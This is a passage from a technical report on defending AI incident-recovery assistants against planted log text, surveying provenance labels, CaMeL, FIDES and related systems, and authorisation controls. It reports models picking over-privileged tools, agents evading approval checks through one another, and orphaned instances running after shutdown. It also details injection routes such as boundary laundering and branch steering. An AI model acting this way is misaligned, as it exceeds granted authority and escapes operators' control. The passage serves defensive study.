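| Rejected hypothesis | The database version caused the slowdown | Suggested by O8; contradicted by O3 and O5 | An old database fault could still contribute |
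| Proposal | Return all twelve checkout servers to release 8.1 | Both inferences, O4, O6, O7 | An engineer has yet to approve it |

A reviewer can now examine the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Memory began to rise at 14:00, while the number of requests was level until 14:35. This timing counts against a heavier workload as the cause and makes a leak much more likely, though it does not prove one. The reviewer can also see that the assistant read the planted message and why it set the message aside.

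The statement that nobody changed the database version needs special care because it rests on the absence of a record. Wu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish finding no record in one set of search results from knowing that none exists anywhere it could be. Knowing that none exists requires grounds for believing that the search covered every relevant source and the whole period. A search that returned only the latest fifty changes, or skipped one database server, would not justify the statement. The record therefore lists the servers and the period covered, and notes that the list was complete.

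### Authentic, true and relevant evidence

Even a complete record can mislead a reader who takes a valid signature or a citation as proof. Evidence is authentic if it came from the stated source and nobody has altered it since. It is true if it matches the world. It supports a claim if its truth would make the claim more likely. Evidence can have any one of these properties without the others.

Suppose a temperature sensor in a chemical plant signs each reading with a secret key. The sensor breaks and keeps reporting 60 °C while the tank heats up to 95 °C. The valid signature shows that the reading is authentic, and a reading of 60 °C would support the claim that the tank is safe if it were true, but it is false. Wu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a record that passes every check may still be untrue, and that authentication does not establish that a source is competent to report on a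 matter. For example, a deployment tool is competent to report that it installed a release, but not that customers can pay again.

Comparing independent measurements gives some protection. Bilal and colleagues propose a test for cloud systems:

$$\text{Consistent} = \mathbf{1}\{d(\phi_m, \phi_t, \phi_\ell) \le \delta\}$$

Here $\phi_m$, $\phi_t$ and $\phi_\ell$ summarise what the metrics, traces and logs indicate, and $d$ measures how far they disagree. The operator sets the limit $\delta$ in advance, using clean data. The result is 1 if the disagreement is within the limit and 0 otherwise. If it is 0, the assistant should seek confirmation or lose some of its authority. A result of 1 does not prove that the evidence is true, because sources that share a fault can agree and still be wrong, like two thermometers calibrated against the same faulty reference.

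The shop's outdated runbook is authentic too, since its own staff wrote it and the hash matches. It also supports the downgrade, because it recommends it. Only the version and validity fields would show that this advice was good for an earlier version of the system but is bad for the current one.

A source can be authentic and accurate and still not support the claim that cites it. Suppose the assistant writes that the database version is causing the errors, and cites the graph of database load. The graph shows only that the load rose, which the repeated requests explain. Signatures, hashes and timestamps can't reveal this mistake, so somebody has to compare the sentence with the graph.

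A check on whether citations match their claims would approve a report based on the planted message, because the log entry is an authentic record of what the visitor typed and its text directly supports the diagnosis that the attacker wants. The list of possible writers would reveal the problem by showing that a visitor could have written the text.

### How often do citations support the claim?

Published results vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that Du and colleagues (2025) tested research assistants on 100 demanding tasks and checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. On DRACO, a 2026 test of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity,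 the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a study by Wu and colleagues (2025), which found that between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. A single unsupported sentence puts a response in this category, so the share of unsupported sentences is a fairer measure. That share was about 30% for GPT-4o with web search.

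Models newer than GPT-4o do not always cite better. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a paper on answering scientific questions from supplied passages, scored how well the cited passages supported each answer, from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417, although its answers were highly relevant to the questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 also did poorly. The researchers' own system, which had extra steps to correct its citations, scored 0.758. Those steps made no statistically significant difference, so they probably do not explain the gap. All the scores came from an automatic metric, and such metrics make mistakes.

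The researchers conclude that the two commercial models answered mostly from what they had learned in training. Such answers may well be correct, but they would still be a problem for a recovery assistant. General knowledge about databases may not apply to the shop's database, and a citation to the shop's logs would hide that the assistant had not relied on them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also describes work by Van Dort and Heuss (2026), who found a possible reason inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. The model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

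None of these tests involved recovery assistants, but Wang, Li and colleagues found a similar weakness when the intrusion investigators they tested cited log records.

An operator can have a second model check the citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) splits this task into three questions: whether the link works, whether the source is on the right topic, and whether it supports the claim. Ordinary software can answer the first, and models usually judge the other two. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, and found no statistically significant difference between them on factual support. This suggests that a cheap model may do the job about as well as an expensive one. However, the reference answers came from a panel of six models, whose verdicts on factual support differed in 115 decisions. *Evaluating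 and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) recommends treating any single automatic verdict as uncertain.

Observations from telemetry are easier to check than the prose in these studies. If the assistant reports that memory rose from 2 GB to 7 GB, a program can repeat the saved query, compare the numbers and reject the report if they differ. The program cannot confirm that the release caused the rise, so the engineer's limited time is best spent checking inferences like that one.

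## How can trusted and untrusted sources be kept apart?

A recovery assistant needs evidence that outsiders can influence. Customers' failed requests are often the earliest sign of a fault, and sometimes the text of a request triggers it. AIOpsShield masks that text, which protects the assistant but also hides clues such as an unusual surname that crashes a checkout. Other designs let software read the untrusted text but restrict how it can affect decisions. They apply information flow control, a computer security method for tracking how data moves through a program. Dorothy Denning published a basic theory of it in 1976.

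### Integrity labels

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Software attaches the label when the data enters the system and carries it along to everything computed from that data. A result takes the lowest label among its inputs. With 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, the label of a result $y$ computed from $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$I(y) = \min\{I(x_1), \dots, I(x_n)\}$$

A summary of ninety-nine runbook pages and one visitor's message is untrusted because the message is untrusted. A label can also be the list of possible writers from a provenance record, and a result's label then combines the lists of all its inputs.

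Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a matching rule for actions. An assistant may take a consequential action $a$ with arguments $v_1, \dots, v_k$ only if

$$\min\{I(a), I(v_1), \dots, I(v_k)\} = 1$$

Here $I(a)$ is the label of the decision to take the action. The rule forbids a rollback to the correct release if untrusted text influenced the decision to roll back.

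This restriction is severe for a language model because its output doesn't show which input sentences influenced it, so the software has to treat all of them as influences. Once the assistant has read a single field filled in by a visitor, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, and it can no longer take any consequential action. In the checkout case, an assistant that reads the error log would lose its permission to repair the service.

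### The dual-model pattern

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. They work together as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the operator's request and decides what to do.
2. When a step requires somebody to read untrusted text, the software passes the text to the quarantined model with a question.
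3. The software stores the answer under a name, such as "summary 1", and shows the privileged model only the name.
4. The privileged model can tell a tool to use "summary 1", and the software inserts the content when it calls the tool.

An attacker can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, but can't make it call a tool. The attacker's text never reaches the privileged model.

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, built an early system of this kind, with a monitor that withholds untrusted results from the planning model. One of their examples shows why labels must follow data through every step. A user asks an assistant to merge an internal file of patient observations with an outside medical study and send the result to a doctor. The study contains an instruction to send the file to an attacker. If the merged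 file kept the internal file's label, the planning model would be allowed to read that instruction.

### CaMeL: a program written before the evidence arrives

Debenedetti and colleagues developed the pattern further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, CaMeL, the planning model writes a complete program before anybody has read the untrusted data. For the checkout case, a simplified program might look like this:

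```
release = registry.latest("checkout")
entries = logs.search("checkout errors", since=release.time)
cause   = quarantined_model("Memory leak or other fault?", entries)
if cause == "memory leak":
    rollback("checkout", to=release.previous)
else:
    call_engineer()
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line, fetching the data and labelling each value by its source. It sends the log entries to the quarantined model, and before each tool call it checks the labels against the operator's policy. The visitor's message can influence the value of `cause`, but it cannot add a line to the program. Since no line downgrades the database, the message cannot trigger a downgrade.

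CaMeL programs use a restricted form of the Python programming language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexible data types and error handling make it hard to guarantee where information flows, and recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that must end.

A larger difficulty for recovery work is that troubleshooters usually choose the next query after seeing the last result. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that most of CaMeL's failures in their tests occurred because the program had been fixed before the data arrived. In some runs, an assistant that could not find data for the requested machine or period returned data for a similar one, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. A recovery program that received yesterday's memory readings this way could wrongly rule out the leak.

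### FIDES: hiding only the untrusted fields

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES, a system that lets the planning model proceed step by step. When a tool returns data, FIDES hides only the fields less trusted than what the model has already read. In the checkout case, the model would see the time, the error code and the memory reading, with a variable name in place of the visitor's text. It could then choose its next query based on the trusted evidence.

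The planning model can use a hidden field in three ways. It can pass the field to a tool without opening it. It can open the field, which makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. Or it can have a quarantined model answer a question about the field in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, but it carries at most one bit of information, so the operator's policy may allow the assistant to act on it.

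FIDES seems better suited to diagnosis than a program written in advance, because its plan can change as trusted evidence comes in. However, a recovery assistant would depend heavily on fixed-form answers, which Costa and colleagues left out of their main tests because few of the test tasks needed them.

### Security and completed tasks in AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and messaging tasks but no recovery tasks. In these simulations, attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return.

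Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025, mainly with GPT-4o. An ordinary assistant carried out the attacker's goal in 152 cases, while FIDES with its label rules switched on did so in none. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers inspected such cases by hand and judged them not to be real injections. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each assistant completed when no attacker was present.

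| Task area | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Messaging | 93 | 20 | 48 |

The simple average task completion rate over the four areas falls from 84% for the unprotected assistant to 42% once the label rules apply, and FIDES raises it to 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES had a completion rate 16 percentage points higher than an ordinary assistant under the same rules, so better models recover part of the loss.

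The perfect security score depends on perfect labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if AgentDojo contained at least one attack through it. An operator cannot label fields this way because they have no list of future attacks.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) independently tested CaMeL with newer models. They ran the sixteen banking tasks three times each without an attacker, then repeated them with planted attacks. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, and the table leaves those out.

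| Model | CaMeL's policy checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Writing the program in advance stopped nearly all of these attacks even without policy checks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attacker needed a tool that a program for the task would never call. The checks stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. With only sixteen different tasks, each completion rate is uncertain by more than twenty percentage points either way. Garby and colleagues point to a similar fall in tests of another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

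### Which parts of the checkout rollback pass?

Suppose the interpreter runs the checkout program under the strict rule. It checks each part of the two possible repairs as follows.

| Repair | Part | Source | Label | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Service: checkout | Operator's task | Trusted | Yes |
| Rollback | Target: release 8.1 | Deployment registry | Trusted | Yes |
| Rollback | Decision to roll back | Quarantined model's reading of the error log | Untrusted | No |
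| Database downgrade | Target version | Visitor's field | Untrusted | No |
| Database downgrade | Decision to downgrade | Visitor's field | Untrusted | No |

The rule stops both the attacker's repair and the correct one, which is a rollback. The rollback's arguments are all trusted, but the symptoms that led to it came from a log that visitors can write to.

The shop can avoid the problem here by basing the decision on trusted evidence alone. Visitors cannot write to the memory readings or the release times, so a program that compares memory use before and after the release can call for a rollback without reading the error log. Many faults do not leave such a clear trace in trusted data, though. For those, the operator has to let untrusted symptoms influence the choice of repair, but also has to limit that influence.

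### Four actions, two bits

Suppose the shop lets the quarantined model's answer select one of four approved runbook actions, and takes every argument from a trusted source. An attacker who controls the answer completely can choose among $n = 4$ actions. His influence on one decision is at most

$$\log_2 n = \log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

The attacker cannot name a database version, a download address or a fifth action. Untrusted data can still select among the branches of a plan, though it cannot add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this influence branch steering.

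The bound limits the number of outcomes but not their severity. Each of the four actions is a reasonable repair for some fault but can do damage at the wrong time.

| Approved action | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the checkout servers | A leak has filled their memory | Customers are in the middle of paying |
| Roll back the latest checkout release | The release caused the fault | The release closed a security hole |
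| Add checkout servers | Customer demand exceeds capacity | The database is overloaded, and each new server adds to its work |
| Switch to the standby database | The main database has failed | The standby is behind and lacks recent orders |

An attacker could reopen a security hole by waiting until the shop releases the fix and then planting log text that describes a memory leak. The assistant would choose an approved action with correct arguments, and that action would undo the fix.

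The bound also weakens if the assistant chooses again after a failed repair, because the attacker can influence each choice. Three rounds with four options each allow $4^3 = 64$ different sequences, or six bits. A cautious operator would limit the number of automatic attempts.

Checking actions against trusted data reduces the attacker's influence. The shop could allow a switch to the standby only if the standby is up to date, and a rollback only if the registry doesn't mark the release as a security fix. If such checks rule out two of the four actions, the attacker's influence falls to one bit. The remaining two actions still need to be tolerable when the diagnosis is wrong.

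A plan with too many branches offers little protection. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. With the policy checks off, an attacker who controlled the file could then use any tool without adding code to the program.

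### Endorsement, careful and careless

Endorsement means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted after a check. Letting an untrusted answer select an action is one form of it. Garby and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sorts incoming email. A quarantined model assigns each message to one of a few fixed categories, and the program endorses the category so it can appear in the subject line of a reply. The sender can influence which category appears but cannot insert their own text.

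Endorsement helps assistants complete more tasks. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an assistant that decides which data to endorse when it writes its program, before it reads anything untrusted. In banking runs with no attacker, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 36 of 48, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Removing endorsement reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

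Endorsement also allowed the only two attacks that succeeded against Randori, out of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the assistant to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file. An engineer who tells a recovery assistant to "apply the fix described in the ticket" makes the same mistake if customers can write tickets, because the trusted instruction lets whoever wrote the ticket choose the fix.

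The check has to address the danger that the original label marked. Costa and colleagues mention that an operator might relabel a document as trusted after it passes an injection filter, but they warn that this weakens the guarantees. The warning matters for recovery assistants because two of the filters that Pasquini and colleagues tested missed every planted diagnosis. If an operator relied on such a filter, a planted diagnosis would be labelled trusted and could pass every later check.

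Checking that a value exists in a trusted list may not be enough either. Suppose the shop accepts the database version in the visitor's message because that version appears in its registry of past versions. The registry also contains an old, vulnerable version. If it lists 32 versions, an attacker can still choose any of them, which gives him five bits of control. A safer rule would ignore the version in the message and permit only the version currently approved by the database administrators.

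### Flaws in the tracking itself

A label is useful only if the software carries it correctly through every step. Garby and colleagues found several gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could accidentally make the value trusted.

Labels can also miss the influence of untrusted text when it causes a program to skip a step. Suppose a recovery program starts with the trusted value "database suspect: yes" and changes it to "no" if the error log does not mention the database. An attacker's message in the log mentions the database, so the program skips the change. The value stays "yes" and keeps its trusted label, although the attacker's text determined it. CaMeL misses this influence because it changes labels only in the branch that runs. FIDES does not try to track influence through branches, because its designers judged that strict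 tracking would block too much useful work.

To rule out such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for assistants in which every value carries a label. They gave a computer-checked proof that it has a property called noninterference. For integrity, this means that if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, the results labelled trusted have the same probabilities, apart from any effect on whether the program finishes. LLMbda blocks leaks through skipped steps by stopping a program that tries to make certain changes under untrusted influence. Stopping a program during an outage can delay recovery, so somebody has to be ready to take over.

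The proof does not cover wrong labels on sources or unwise endorsements. LLMbda treats unlabelled data as trusted, so if a developer forgets to label an untrusted source, the system will trust it. A recovery system should use the opposite default. For example, a new log field added by the checkout developers should remain untrusted until somebody has established who can write to it.

### False values with correct labels

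Even a correct label shows only who could write a value. For example, the shop's count of failed requests is labelled trusted, although visitors can raise it by sending requests that fail.

FIDES produced a similar case in AgentDojo's banking tasks. The user asked the assistant to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted descriptions of the transactions but showed the amounts, which the researchers had labelled trusted. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. Costa and colleagues count this as following the policy. But anyone who sends a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider could trigger the password change by choosing an amount that looks suspicious.

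The operator of a recovery assistant should ask who can influence a measurement as well as who records it. If outsiders can influence a measurement, the assistant should compare it with one they cannot easily influence before it acts.

### Stored memory and summaries

Labels often disappear when an assistant saves what it has learned, so one wrong diagnosis is more likely to support the next. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests of "authority collapse", in which a memory system keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. This occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In the checkout case, "a visitor claimed that the database version causes slowdowns" might be saved as "the database version causes slowdowns". The assistant could then recall the sentence in the next incident as its own finding.

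Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions in those tests. However, a model assigned these labels, and an attacker may be able to mislead it. Where possible, ordinary software should instead copy the label from the source.

The software must also ignore any claims about provenance that appear inside the text. In a replay of recorded assistant runs, one planted line about the origin of some data defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to match each result with the tool call that the software had issued.

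If an assistant condenses a long investigation into one summary, a single field filled in by a visitor makes the whole summary untrusted, including the memory readings and release times. An operator may then be tempted to relax the rule. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or labelling each claim within a summary.

### Messages between assistants

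Large operators may divide the work on an incident among several assistants, with one searching logs, one making changes and one coordinating the others. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue that individually safe assistants can form an unsafe system. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three assistants that each ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and no policy checks.

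A user asked the coordinating assistant to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Another assistant fetched the data, which contained an attacker's instruction, and the coordinator correctly treated the data as untrusted. But it then put the summary in a written request to the messaging assistant, which treated every request from the coordinator as trusted. The messaging assistant's planning model therefore read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. In the checkout case, the coordinator could launder the downgrade advice by writing "fix the problem described here" above a summary of the error log.

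Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and data. The receiving planning model reads the instruction, which may contain only trusted text. It cannot open the data, which travels separately as named variables and keeps its labels. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

The researchers tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with several assistants, using 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL on each assistant separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL assistants used boundary laundering. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. These attacks are too weak to measure how much the defence adds for the newest models.

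The drop in completed tasks was clearer in AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, such as finding the sensors that could reveal an overheating compressor. Running CaMeL on each assistant lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. These tasks resemble diagnosis more closely than AgentDojo's do, but the comparison excluded 29 tasks that were impossible to complete as written.

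Multi-CaMeL uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it has the same gap with skipped steps. Its guarantee also applies only where each assistant takes requests from a single superior, and Peters-Gill and colleagues have not extended it to assistants that exchange messages as equals or share a memory. Incident teams often work in a shared chat channel where engineers, monitoring tools and several assistants post. An assistant that takes instructions from this channel needs a reliable label on every message. It should also treat text quoted from a log as untrusted, even when a team member posted it.

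## Who may approve and carry out a recovery action?

Even if every source is labelled correctly, the assistant may propose the database downgrade because the shop's own two-year-old runbook recommends it. The shop then depends on its authorisation rules, which determine who may change a database version and who must agree first.

### Roles and their limits

Under role-based authorisation, an engineer receives the on-call permissions when their week on call starts and loses them when it ends. A reviewer can check a short list of roles instead of every employee's permissions.

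Two older principles shape the list of who may approve and carry out a recovery action. Under least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975, each person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. Separation of duties comes from accounting, where the person who requests a payment may not also approve it.

Least privilege matters for recovery assistants because language models often pick a more powerful tool than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks that a weaker tool could complete, and most of them sometimes used a stronger one. The rate of unnecessary use stayed below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. It rose substantially after a tool had failed, which happens often during an outage.

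Telling the model how powerful each tool is helps only partly. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran 544 scenarios on eight models. The information reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models only delayed using the powerful tool until the standard ones had failed. With an added instruction to use the least privilege, the best configuration completed 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%. Withholding such tools from the assistant altogether is safer.

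A list of permitted tools is still too coarse, because one deployment tool may be able to install both checkout release 8.1 and an old database version. The shop's policy gate has to check the values that the assistant passes to the tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three frameworks for building AI agents. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, all three control which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values passed to them by default.

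Separation of duties also needs care when programs take part. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry warning that agents can evade the rule by sending approvals through one another. If the shop had a second assistant approve the first one's proposals, and the two used the same model and read the same log, the planted message could mislead both assistants.

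### When the requester is a program

An assistant that logs in with an engineer's account has all her permissions, and its actions look the same as hers in the audit log. The assistant needs its own identity, which the organisation can restrict or disable without locking out the engineer.

A person can also lend the assistant some of her permissions, which is called delegation. The on-call engineer might allow it to return the checkout service to an earlier release until 15:30. If the assistant then hands the work to a separate deployment assistant, it should pass on no more than it received:

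$$P_{\text{engineer}} \supseteq P_{\text{assistant}} \supseteq P_{\text{deployment assistant}}$$

Each $P$ is the set of permissions available for this task at one step. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require cryptographic proof that the authority at every step traces back to a grant by a human. The deployment service could then verify the engineer's original grant instead of relying on the assistant's claim about it.

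A program usually proves its permissions by presenting a credential, a piece of data that works like a key. Many credentials work for whoever holds them, so someone who steals one can use it from elsewhere. A credential that expires after ten minutes gives the thief less time than one that lasts a year. Jing describes a draft framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which a program would declare why it needs permissions before receiving them. The permissions would be narrow, temporary and granted only when needed. An auditor could later compare the declared purpose with what the program did.

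Short credential lifetimes also help when somebody stops an assistant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "orphaned instances", which keep running after their supervisor has stopped. If the shop shuts down its coordinating assistant, a deployment assistant might keep restarting servers for as long as its credential is valid.

### The confused deputy

A program with wide permissions can do harm on behalf of a user who lacks them. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) recounts the classic example, in which a compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory that also held a billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

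An ordinary request can lead a recovery assistant to make this mistake. Suppose a customer support employee who has no permission to change the database writes in the incident channel, "Please put the database back to last year's version." If the assistant has an administrator's credentials and obeys, the database accepts the command because the credentials are valid.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a similar example about salary records and concludes that the agent should act with the user's permissions. The shop can enforce this by allowing only those actions that both parties may take:

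$$P_{\text{request}} = P_{\text{requester}} \cap P_{\text{assistant}}$$

The intersection for the support employee's request contains no database changes. The intersection for a visitor who plants text in the error log is empty, because the visitor has no permissions on the shop's systems.

The difficulty is identifying who requested an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that a user has asked only to summarise invoices. A stranger has emailed a payment request to the inbox, and the assistant forwards it to a finance assistant without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The payment service recognises the finance assistant's credential but has no record that the request began with a stranger's email. The request has to include its integrity labels and chain of grants so that the last service to receive it can check them.

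An alert may also start the assistant without a request from anyone. The shop then has to define the assistant's permissions in advance, as a standing grant for which a named employee is responsible.

### Roles for the checkout case

The following table shows one way the shop could assign permissions.

| Role | May do alone | Needs someone else's approval | May not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery assistant | Read telemetry and change records; propose actions | Roll back the latest checkout release | Change the database version; approve any action; use emergency access |
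| On-call engineer | Restart checkout servers; approve the assistant's rollback | Carry out a rollback that she proposed herself | Change the database version or the gate's rules |
| Database administrator | Approve and carry out database changes that somebody else proposed | Carry out a database change that she proposed herself | Release checkout software |
| Incident lead | Open emergency access for a named engineer | – | Use the access that she has opened |
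| Engineer with emergency access | For 30 minutes, switch to the standby database or disconnect a failing service | Change the database version | Alter the audit log or extend her own access |
| Gate maintainer | Draft changes to the gate's rules | Put the changes into effect | Carry out recovery actions |
| Auditor | Read the audit log | – | Change any system |

Emergency access is for when the normal rules would prolong an outage, such as when the main database fails and no administrator answers the phone. It requires two people, expires automatically and alerts the security team as soon as the incident lead opens it. The shop should review every use the next day. If engineers need it every week, the normal roles are probably too narrow.

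### A test of separated duties

Jing tested how much protection separating duties provides. His paper is a single-author preprint, and he ran the tests on one Windows computer. His design splits the work among a planner that drafts actions, a policy gate that checks them, an executor that runs only what the gate has passed, and an auditor that reviews the records. The gate can allow an action, refuse it or refer it to a human.

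The 313 test cases comprised 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberately broken set-ups. Jing compared eight variants of the system, from direct execution without checks to the full design inside an operating-system sandbox, which restricts the files a program can change, however its commands are written. The table shows four of the variants, with attack success measured on the 117 disguised operations that could run.

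| Variant | Successful attacks | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The gate made the largest difference, but 36 attacks still got past the full design, and the sandbox stopped 27 of them. An operator who installed the gate without the sandbox would get much less protection than the final figure shows. To check the sandbox separately, Jing ran 88 attacks with and without it. The sandbox stopped 45 attacks that otherwise went through, and no attack succeeded only with the sandbox on.

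The 7.7% comes partly from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 he could evaluate (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because these were not the five attacks his model had predicted. Only one of the five was a clear escape from the sandbox.

Refusing normal tasks is a real drawback in an outage. The sandbox blocked 6 of the 54 normal tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox permitted changes in fewer places. An operator can reduce such refusals by setting the same boundaries for both.

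Jing also tried simply telling models to seek approval before any dangerous action. He gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and had each judge 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. At the most predictable setting, each model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 49% to 71% of the cases, depending on the model.

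In all these attack rates, a request for human approval counts as permission, a rule Jing chose to cover assistants that can approve their own requests. With an attentive human, both the instructed models and the gate would do better. Under the same rule, the full design with the sandbox still wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous operations. The models were tested on only a sample of the cases, so the comparison with the gate is approximate, but the gap is too wide for sampling to explain.

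### Approve the exact content, and only once

Suppose the on-call engineer approves a script that rolls back the checkout service. If her approval refers only to the description "roll back checkout to 8.1", an attacker or a faulty program could replace the script before it runs, and the approval would still appear valid.

Jing's first version checked that the description was unchanged but did not check the file that would run. In a test with seven altered files, two ran after approval and deleted a decoy file. Once the executor also checked the file, none of the seven ran. Across the wider set of tampering and reuse attempts, the same check raised the share the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

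An earlier version also blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. After Jing made approvals single-use, it blocked every attempt. Reuse could harm the shop even without an attacker. Suppose the shop installs release 8.3 at 17:00 to close a security hole. If the assistant then reuses the afternoon's approval to return to 8.1, it reopens the hole.

For the checkout rollback, a safe sequence would be:

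1. The gate stores the exact script and computes its hash.
2. The engineer reviews the script and its effects, and her approval includes the hash.
3. Just before running the script, the executor computes the hash again and stops if it differs.
4. The executor records the approval as used.

Jing's tests revealed four defects in his own system, including the unchecked file and the reusable approval. Design reviews had caught none of them. One defect made two types of request fail every time, which looked like stricter security in the overall results. The system also lost audit records when several programs wrote at once.

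Even single-use credentials can let one approval take effect twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that crashes, retries or makes a new plan may request a fresh credential for an action that a person approved once and that has already run. The new credential then lets the action run again. If the shop approved four extra checkout servers, a repeat would bring the total added to eight, and each one would put more load on the database.

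Xu and colleagues conclude that the service issuing credentials must keep a lasting record of the approved action, its approval and how many times it may still be run. The system that carries out the action should also recognise a repeated request and not perform the action again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends storing this record outside the model's input so that retries and summaries can't erase it.

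If the executor crashes after rolling back seven of the twelve servers, the shop would have two releases running, much like Knight Capital, and under a strict count it would have no approval left to finish the job. The approval could instead specify the intended result, release 8.1 on all twelve servers, and let the executor roll back only the remaining servers.

### Permission that ends during the repair

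The permissions for a recovery may change while it is under way. The engineer's shift may end, or a colleague may withdraw the approval after finding a problem with release 8.1.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of checking permissions. The static version relied on the permissions it had read at the start of the session, while the live version checked them again before every sensitive operation. The tests covered file changes, uploads, database queries and payments. In 112 cases, the permission was out of date, for example because someone had withdrawn it, it had expired or the policy had changed. The live checks stopped all 112 of these operations and the static checks stopped none. The live version also completed all 16 legitimate recoveries in which the permission was still valid, and all 16 in which it first had to replace outdated evidence.

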